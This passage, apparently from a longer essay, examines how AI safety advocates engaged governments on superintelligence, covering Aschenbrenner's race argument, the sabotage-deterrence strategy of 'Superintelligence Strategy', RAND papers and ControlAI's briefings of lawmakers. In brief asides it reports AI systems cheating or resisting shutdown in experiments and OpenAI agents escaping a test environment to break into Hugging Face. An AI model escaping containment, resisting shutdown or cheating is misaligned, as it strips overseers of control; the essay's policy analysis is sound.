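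As of October 2026, the reply has held up better than the warning. No catastrophe on the scale the 2023 statements warned of has happened, but AI has advanced so quickly that the alarm does not look silly, and governments pay more attention to the most powerful systems than they did then. This could change if progress stalls before the author's test date, which is more than a year away. The advice not to mistake attention for agreement still applies, because governments that take advanced AI seriously disagree about whether to restrain it or build it faster.

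## The turn to national security

Most people who warned governments about advanced AI in 2023 talked about its dangers, but in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner focused mainly on its power. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligence, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that predicted superintelligence before the end of the decade and urged the United States to build it before China did. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted his roots in effective altruism. Many of the people who had kept quiet about AGI came from the same movement, and some of them had been most afraid of giving the US government this message.

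### Winning as a safety plan

Aschenbrenner argues in the essay *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give a country the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, so it could make decades of military progress in a few years. His example of such a lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

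He thinks this advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an arsenal, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

China was behind in 2024, but he thought it could catch up. It could already make adequate chips, and in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the rest, and he expected the key discoveries behind AGI to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless American companies became much more secure.

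His argument about safety follows from the same premises. In a close race neither side can risk slowing down, but a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its systems safe. (The FHI race model gives the same result.) He considers a treaty fanciful for a similar reason. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a state that secretly broke a treaty could win outright. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits.

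*The Project* predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing does, rather than being nationalised outright.

Aschenbrenner states all three things that researchers used to leave out, but he emphasizes them very differently. He uses the word AGI throughout and makes the power claim about as strongly as possible. In *Parting Thoughts*, he also warns that people might use superintelligence for "mutual annihilation", or create something they cannot fully control. But he calls these dangers manageable, and dismisses those who want an indefinite pause as "doomers" with unworkable proposals. An official who accepts all this has much more reason to hurry than to slow down.

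That was the outcome Brian Tomasik's friend had feared in 2013. Aschenbrenner implies that progress in AI will soon make both governments take AGI seriously anyway. But he also wrote as if China's leaders had not yet recognized its importance. If he was right, a widely read essay about how America might disarm its rivals was an attention hazard, and he does not weigh that risk in these essays. Katzke and Futerman argue that advocates of an American project give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

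Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He mentions making a large, leveraged bet in early 2023 on the chip company Nvidia, which would profit from the build-up he recommends. That does not make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his assumptions carefully. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind his forecast of AGI by 2027. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the forecast now looks less doubtful than his claims about war and treaties.

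### Turning the argument around

Katzke and Futerman's case that a race defeats itself starts from the premises of those who want one. If an American project could end China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China would see it as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, and hope to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only under one of three conditions:

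- China does not understand what superintelligence means, but the case for racing assumes that it does.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
- China thinks it can win, which implies a close race that America might lose.

Their argument about losing control has a similar structure. An AI able to overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's too. It would also be decisive only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and an AI is likely to be hardest to control when its abilities are growing that fast.

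Finally, Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever commanded such a system would have too much power at home for democracy to survive. Aschenbrenner uses a similar fear to argue for a government project. He would not trust the head of a company with a weapon that could overthrow the state, whereas constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to companies, but a weaker answer to Katzke and Futerman, because he also warns that a dictator's robot soldiers would obey every order, and an elected leader's might too.

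Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back from building powerful AI if it believed the other would too. The trust they would need depends on the stakes. In Katja Grace's game, where building it carries a 50% risk of disaster, a player should hold back only if the rival is at least 80% likely to do the same. A treaty without inspections could hardly give either country that much confidence.

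The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors could catch cheating in time. Aschenbrenner thinks secretly racing to build superintelligence would be too easy and too tempting. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. Their argument was more plausible for a separate government programme than for companies that sell AI to the public while trying to make it smarter.

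Critics on the EA Forum objected to treating AI as a security matter. They drew on the theory of securitisation, which holds that people create security threats partly by describing political problems as threats. *Against Aschenbrenner* compares his account with the narratives that a 2023 study by Sears found most dangerous when great powers faced threats to human existence. It also criticises him for not properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

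Another critic, a student of international relations, argued in early 2025 that national security is not the same as international security. American dominance might lead other states to unite against it, and treating every advance in AI as a threat could cause the rivalry that people feared. The critic added that the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 despite an overwhelming technological advantage, because most wars are limited and depend on political will. This last point does not weaken Aschenbrenner's argument much, because his argument concerns a struggle for survival, and the critic agreed that technology would be critical in a total war.

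The point about framing is stronger. Governments could treat some developments as security matters, such as the unrestricted release of very capable models or the use of AI in weapons, without treating all progress that way. But the critic was unsure what to do instead and thought it might already be too late to change course. The critics' theory also has a limit, because some dangers are security problems whatever researchers call them, as when spies can steal a model that helps people make biological weapons.

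### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one state complete dominance, but thought that trying to get it would be disastrous. Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, runs CAIS, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. One of his coauthors had told Congress that America must win. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

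"Superintelligence Strategy" considers how China would react to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. If America lost control of the system, China might perish with everyone else. If America kept control, China would be at America's mercy. Either way, China would have a strong reason to stop the project, and many ways to do it. Its agents could tamper with the training data, or its hackers could damage a training run so subtly that the result was merely disappointing. They could also attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort China could fire missiles at the data centre. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

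Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking data centres that only run ordinary AI services.

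The second part of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, using licences, inspections and location tracking built into the chips. They would also try to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. The third part is competitiveness, which includes making chips at home in case Taiwan's supply fails, attracting foreign scientists and adopting AI-enabled weapons.

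Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the word superintelligence to AGI, and they state both the extinction claim and the power claim bluntly. They write that if a country let AI systems carry out AI research at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Officials who feared defeat might tolerate a risk of 10% or more from AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

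Hendrycks and colleagues try to use the claim that AGI would bring power as an argument for restraint, adding that rivals have heard it too and will not let anyone win. This reply is ingenious, but it works only if governments believe the claim, because a state that doubts it has little reason to risk a war over another state's data centre. Their strategy therefore requires every major power to recognise that AGI would bring power, which some researchers had hoped no government would notice.

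Katzke and Futerman had described the same possible attacks three months earlier, as a way that a race could lead to war between great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack would usually be enough. They favour quiet sabotage, which they note would be easier to hide because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and try again. Open attacks would send a clearer message but carry a greater risk of retaliation. Clear warnings in advance, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

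### Would AGI defeat nuclear weapons?

In September 2025 RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published five papers they had commissioned. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagreed about much of what Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks had taken for granted. Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET, which left AGI out of its advice, and was now among the donors to RAND's AGI initiative. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

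The political scientist James Fearon disputes the power claim, citing *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* as examples of it. He argues that AGI is very unlikely to make it safe to invade a nuclear power. The nuclear power could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, and choose its moves at random so that no AI could predict them. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. The attacker would need an enormously complicated operation to work the first time, without a realistic test beforehand.

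This would be very demanding. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attack destroys each with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent, there is still about a 95% chance that at least one warhead survives. The attacker would have a much better chance if a single flaw, for example in the command system, could disable the whole arsenal. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence might switch off every weapon remotely. To prevent that, Fearon would isolate the command system thoroughly. He admits he does not know what a state could do against an AGI able to brainwash or blackmail its leaders, though he thinks the state might then have more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

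If Fearon is right, being second to build AGI would not be fatal, and most of the case for a desperate race fails. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and undermine trust in society.

Karl Mueller points out, however, that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. Even if nobody could really disarm a nuclear power, a government that thought its rival was about to do so might attack first. Persuading officials of the power claim could therefore be dangerous even if the claim is false. This is perhaps the best argument in the new literature for the old caution, but it is also a reason to bring sceptics like Fearon to the same officials, which researchers could not do by staying silent.

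In his paper for RAND, Miles Brundage discusses war and espionage at length but emphasises cooperation, as he had urged newcomers to do in 2017. He argues that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, and that both could agree on minimum standards for safety and security. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that advanced AI needs and how their owners use them. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to chips, then face trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action.

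Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which no state can tell how far its rivals have got. She would therefore prefer faster development, as long as governments could observe one another's progress. She also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a crisis might escalate. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but competition gives states and companies good reason to hide what they have.

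Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work, because civilian and military AI are often the same and inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to make military systems recognisable. Their argument counts against Katzke and Futerman's hopes for inspection, but Brundage thinks checks are feasible for the most advanced systems, even if they are hopeless for the rest.

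All these papers discuss AGI openly, and they critically examine the power claim, which Aschenbrenner had mostly asserted. Extinction is less prominent in them. Brundage warns of catastrophe if humans lose control of AI, while Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger.

### Why address security officials?

Aschenbrenner's main stated reason for involving the government is its authority. He argues in *The Project* that only a government can vet researchers thoroughly, call on intelligence agencies, protect data centres from attack and enforce rules abroad. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI began to improve itself, when officials might have to make dangerous decisions from week to week. He also expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. It is fairly safe to infer that he chose his audience because of its budget, though he does not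 say so.

He also thinks the government will step in whatever anyone says, and that it would do better to start early than in the middle of a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write that governments already see AI as a route to military dominance, and that trying to keep them out cannot change this. These statements come closest to explaining why the old caution no longer seemed useful. If officials are going to race anyway, researchers can only influence how they do it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that governments already have experience with dangerous technologies and could adapt existing tools such as export controls.

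All three works treat theft and weapons as dangers in their own right. The idea that these dangers persuade officials because they are concrete is mostly an inference, but Aschenbrenner comes close to stating it. He predicts that every member of Congress will have a strong opinion once the extent of Chinese spying becomes clear. Brundage could already point to a reported 2023 hack of OpenAI and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google, whereas nobody can cite a past case of superintelligence escaping control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them.

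The claim that security appeals to both parties is also an inference. The closest statement is Aschenbrenner's remark that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration". The inference is plausible, since congressional staff had repeatedly asked Akash Wasil about losing to China. But Wasil had also found allies in both parties for work on extinction risk, so advocates did not need the power claim to get Republicans and Democrats to listen.

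Embarrassment about AGI had also faded. Aschenbrenner recalls that before 2023 it was a "fringe topic you'd be hesitant to associate with". His essays may have changed minds within the AI safety world. One reader wrote on LessWrong that *Situational Awareness* had moved them sharply towards national security, though that reader may not be typical.

### Superintelligence in official language

Governments now discuss AGI in terms that would have sounded eccentric a decade ago. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman, who quote the proposal, judged a month later that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet done much to change American policy. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council,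 according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Two days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). There is little evidence that AI safety advocates brought any of this about. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with taking the idea of a Manhattan Project into the mainstream five months before the Commission adopted it, which makes some influence plausible. But people in Silicon Valley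 had been discussing such a project for years, and by 2026 governments could see for themselves what the companies were building.

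## Briefing lawmakers about extinction

In December 2024 the non-profit ControlAI began contacting British lawmakers. Its staff told them about the risk of extinction from superintelligence without softening it, and asked for their public support. The campaign is the closest thing to a test of how politicians would have responded to a plain warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Akash Wasil's meetings in 2023 did not show this, because he rarely made extinction his main point. Governments were using the word superintelligence freely by 2026, but that does not show how they would have responded to such a warning.

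### Cold emails, meetings and signatures

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff emailed lawmakers to ask for meetings, where they explained superintelligence, the risk of extinction and what governments could do about it. They then asked each lawmaker to sign a short statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. They add that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

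Published counts of the campaign's results differ in the dates and countries they cover. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* covers results up to January 2026, and the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), updated the count in March. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the approach, gave separate British figures in February. An assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author has the latest count.

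| Date in 2026 | Briefings | British supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Over 200 lawmakers, in several countries | Over 110 | ControlAI |
| February | Over 150 lawmakers, in Britain | 112 | Alfour |
| March | 279 lawmakers, in several countries | Over 110 | Andrea |
| May | Over 160 meetings, in Britain | 125 | lgonza |

All these figures come from ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclosed this and that ControlAI had commented on their draft. Their conclusion that donors should give ControlAI more money therefore deserves somewhat less weight. Outsiders can count the signatures, because the names are public, but they can't check how many meetings took place or what anyone said in them.

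About three people did the parliamentary work in Britain. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. On 8 January a peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When peers returned to AI risk a few days later, Lord Leong replied for the government by listing the international forums where Britain was promoting safety standards.

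Samuel Buteau, a ControlAI employee who had previously worked with Yoshua Bengio, did most of the organization's work in Canada. ControlAI says the effort he led briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Its staff also testified to two Senate committees and two House committees. ControlAI credits its work for a series of hearings on superintelligence, where the other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

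The American effort was smaller. According to lgonza, ControlAI had little more than one full-time employee working on it, and in about nine months it met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices. ControlAI describes this work as more than 100 briefings "for members of Congress and staff", so most of the people it briefed were probably staff.

### How much a signature is worth

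About half of the British lawmakers who met with ControlAI and did not already support its campaign signed after the meeting. That rate is high, but lawmakers who agree to meet a stranger about extinction are probably more curious about the subject than those who ignore the email. If ControlAI met 160 different lawmakers, a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from lawmakers who signed by email or before the meeting started, and apparently needed little persuading.

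Signing was also easy. The sentence about extinction is about what scientists and company heads have said, so a lawmaker could sign without believing that extinction was likely. Labour MPs who signed were asking their own party's government to keep its promise.

One sceptic looked up five of the MPs who had signed by early 2026, a very small sample, and found that only one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. The others had said nothing about AI or had talked about topics like deepfakes and data centres. The sceptic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion that February about the harms of AI chatbots, which suggests that a few dozen MPs will support many kinds of complaint about AI.

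lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it one of the fastest. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, had won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained supporters at about twice that rate. But the comparison depends on whom one counts. If it includes only MPs, both campaigns recruited about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 in its first year. ControlAI did have a less familiar subject. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and many Conservative MPs wanted a referendum before anyone asked them to sign a pledge.

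Most of ControlAI's supporters also had little power over policy. Backbench MPs rarely decide what a government does, and the Lords can delay most laws but not block them. From late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza and their co-author found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

### Were the experts wrong?

Alfour used the campaign's results to attack the earlier caution. He said many experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some had warned of "downside risks" and recommended discussing current issues instead. "They were wrong," he wrote. In his experience, most lawmakers had never heard the argument, and persuading them was "literally the easiest step". He blamed the caution on what he called "the Spectre", a tendency among people who feared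 extinction to keep finding respectable alternatives to telling anyone in power about it, such as technical research or campaigns about milder risks.

More than 100 lawmakers from rival parties signed a statement that mentions both extinction and superintelligence, so anyone who thought politicians could not hear the message at all was mistaken. But Alfour does not name the experts or quote their advice, so it is hard to tell what they had predicted. Those who feared that a law would be badly written or that the subject would become partisan may not know for years whether they were right.

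The sceptic who had looked up the MPs argued similarly that the experts had given poor advice if they told ControlAI to campaign on deepfakes, as it once had. But if they told it to support Britain's AI Security Institute and better testing of AI systems, the sceptic said, nobody yet knows whether that or ControlAI's approach will achieve more. Alfour replied that he had meant to expose a pattern of avoidance, and that many people consider it dishonest to work on AI policy while hiding a belief that AI could cause extinction.

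The head of a French think tank that briefs officials on AI has seen the same avoidance. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single risk. They feared that officials who disagreed with one warning would dismiss the whole submission. The think tank declined to sign, though it had removed a page about risks from its own website to look more institutional.

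But the same person doubts that persuasion is easy. In research on doorstep canvassing, ten-minute conversations shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and a half-hour meeting with a minister's busy adviser might do no better. This can be reconciled with ControlAI's results, because a lawmaker can sign a statement at the end of a meeting without changing their priorities.

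The campaign is fairly good evidence that some advisers were too timid in 2024, but it provides very little evidence about whether their predecessors were too timid when they stayed silent in the 2010s, mainly because of its timing. ControlAI began two years after ChatGPT's release, and Alfour says the evidence he shares most is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. A researcher who visited a ministry in 2015 had nothing comparable to show.

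### Embarrassment or the message

Nate Soares had argued in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame. In his view, officials are more likely to take seriously the idea that AI could kill everyone if advocates treat it as a serious and widely shared concern than if they treat it as embarrassing.

He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity within three years.

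Soares's other evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Soares acknowledged how selective this evidence was. It shows that some officials were less shocked than advocates expected, but the public silence of those members of Congress suggests that they, too, found the subject embarrassing.

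Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction. They did not, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would hold America back in its race with China, and that JD Vance had said it would protect established companies from competition. He took these remarks as a sign that politicians had mistaken a warning about extinction for ordinary regulation of a new industry. He admitted that the episode fit both his view and his friend's.

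A critic replied that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and that nobody had explained whose opposition it would have overcome. Soares said that, as far as he could remember, he too had expected his version to be less likely to pass, but to do more to improve public conversation.

ControlAI's results are consistent with Soares's theory but can't confirm it. To separate the effect of an advocate's confidence from the effect of the argument, someone would have to send confident and embarrassed advocates to make the same argument to similar lawmakers.

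Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known case for a gentler tone in his essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", which *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length. (Eschatology is the study of the end of the world.) Clark thought that people who believed AI could end the world often failed to notice "how completely crazy they sound", or to sympathise with the policymakers they were talking to. He imagined a senior official who thinks about a land war in Europe over coffee, worries about inflation at breakfast, and reads at work that seventeen groups are planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the official that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the official deals with it now.

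The official would also get little reward for helping. If the policies worked, they would prevent a disaster that most people had never heard of, and the AI expert would say the policies had only gained some time. Clark was not telling anyone to keep quiet, and a commenter on Noosphere89's post took his point as a reason to keep talking while remembering how strange the idea sounds, since it may seem less crazy the fourth time an official hears it.

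Clark and Soares disagree less than their tones suggest, because Soares wanted advocates to be frank in what they said and accepted that arrogance causes a backlash. They differ on whether advocates should expect to sound crazy. The signatures support Soares's view, at least for lawmakers willing to hold a meeting. Clark's point about competing priorities is better supported, since many more lawmakers have signed the statement than have made superintelligence a main concern.

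### What changed in Congress

The head of the French think tank also reported that 39 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. Of these, 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats. The figure seems to come from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group. The think tank's head acknowledged having "skin in this game" because he or she does similar work.

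According to the same report, the number was a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every five and a half months. It cannot have doubled that fast for the whole period, because even one member in early 2023 would have become well over 100 by mid-2026. A rise from five to 39 would mean a doubling about every 14 months.

*What Washington Says About AGI* counts fewer members, roughly 20, who take AGI seriously. It used one language model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and it warns that the results are subjective and noisy. The two counts do not conflict, since a politician can mention AGI without taking it seriously.

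Soares's critic thought the change in Washington was almost entirely due to more capable AI. Soares partly agreed, but said congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that experiments in which AI systems cheated or resisted being shut down had persuaded people as much as new capabilities had. He also thought blunt advocates had caused much of the change by bringing this evidence to Congress. His account is plausible, but blunt advocacy and better AI came at the same time, so the timing alone can't show how much each contributed.

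Events in the summer of 2026 make advocates' influence even harder to judge. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, links such incidents to growing concern in Congress about loss of control. Earlier briefings may have helped lawmakers understand what had happened, but the incident would have alarmed many of them anyway.

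### From signatures to bills

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

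On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. But the letter is better evidence than the original statement, because many signatories were endorsing a ban that their own government opposed.

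In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in late September that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until new safety rules were in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Both bills went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what kind of AI legislation would follow.

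The American bill was also easy for opponents to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presented it as a socialist plan for government control of AI and criticised ControlAI for advising on it. This is only one article on a partisan site, but it is the kind of polarisation that a cautious adviser might have worried about.

Burnham has been the most senior politician to take up the warning. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves faster than people could control them. He promised to seek an international agreement on human control during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, but did not propose a ban. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute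 and conversations with AI company leaders. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office before May, but nothing in Burnham's announcement connects it to that briefing.

### Did anyone respond by calling for a race?

Neither ControlAI nor lgonza reports that any lawmaker responded to a briefing by calling for a race to superintelligence. But a campaign would have little reason to publicise such a case, and most of the lawmakers briefed were in Britain, Canada and Germany, which are not leading contenders to build superintelligence. The responses of the 18 members of Congress are more relevant, but that is a small sample.

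ControlAI also discourages racing by telling lawmakers that superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti answers the question about China by calling for international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The campaign therefore tests the extinction claim but not the power claim, as the 2016 submissions to the White House did.

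Some members of Congress do think mainly about the race to AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists two Republican representatives, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, who take AGI seriously but worry only about losing to China. There is no sign that ControlAI had briefed either of them. Others also worry about losing control of AI. At a House hearing in June 2025 on why American AI "must lead", Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any state, "including our own", might lose control of superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

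Vance came closest to the response that cautious researchers had feared. In 2025, after he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the dangers of superintelligence, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The cadets at West Point had made much the same argument to David Chalmers more than a decade earlier. But Vance did not call for a race, and Miotti reports that by September 2026 he was telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

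## What the silence cost and what it may have gained

By mid-2023 officials were asking about advanced AI, and many people in AI safety felt they had little ready to offer. A longtime reader of the forum LessWrong asked why in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). Critics have since also blamed the caution for leaving the field with too few advocates, reducing people's trust in it, and letting companies and security hawks explain AGI to governments first. But the caution may have helped by delaying competition between states over AGI.

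### No plans in the drawer

The LessWrong reader thought that between about 2010 and 2020 the field could have trained people to talk to journalists, written material for every level of education, paid for policy advocates, and spent a generation placing sympathetic people in government. The reader later added that all this was obvious only in hindsight.

Several people replied that hardly anyone had been around to do it. One pointed out that the field was tiny until 2022 and that some of its members had prepared about as well as anyone could. Jason Matheny had co-chaired the task force behind a US strategic plan for AI in 2016 before he founded CSET, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had been writing for Vox since 2018. The same person thought that any detailed plan would have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to ask for or which objections to expect.

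A former junior researcher at FHI described the shortage from the inside. In about 2019, staff there discussed the growing hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. The researcher expected an open fight once worries about AI went mainstream, and suggested that the two camps visit each other's conferences and that papers explain one camp's concerns in the other's terms, but nobody had time. A project to test ways of talking publicly about extinction failed for the same reason. FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation, but each might get a fifth of one junior person's time. Even with hindsight, the researcher thought FHI's staff had chosen their priorities well. Toby Ord, for example, had been writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations later read.

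Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety anticipated the change and, in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, shifted much of his time from technical work to outreach. He expected Google to treat AI as a threat to its search engine once models passed a certain score on a standard test, and he had noticed at a party that well-connected people were becoming anxious. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk and began a long overview of possible catastrophes. He also held back a finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

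The competition was controversial on LessWrong because it looked too much like political advocacy. One of the people involved said the forum's norms had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do such work. This is some of the most direct evidence in the discussion that a norm of restraint had a downside, and it dates from only months before ChatGPT was released.

Another participant rejected the question's premise, arguing that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT because of 20 years of groundwork. This person cited the credible signatories the Center for AI Safety had found for its statement on extinction, sympathetic newspaper coverage, and the British government's funding of safety research. That is a fair point about the scientists and executives who signed, since they endorsed an argument the field had spent years developing. It is less convincing about officials, who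 wanted draft laws. Akash Wasil had only an outline to show them when he visited Congress that spring.

A researcher at an AI company who had expected the subject to go mainstream admitted being surprised by how suddenly it did. The researcher had assumed the field's requests would grow gradually as more people became convinced, and now wished the field had prepared some "huge asks" in advance.

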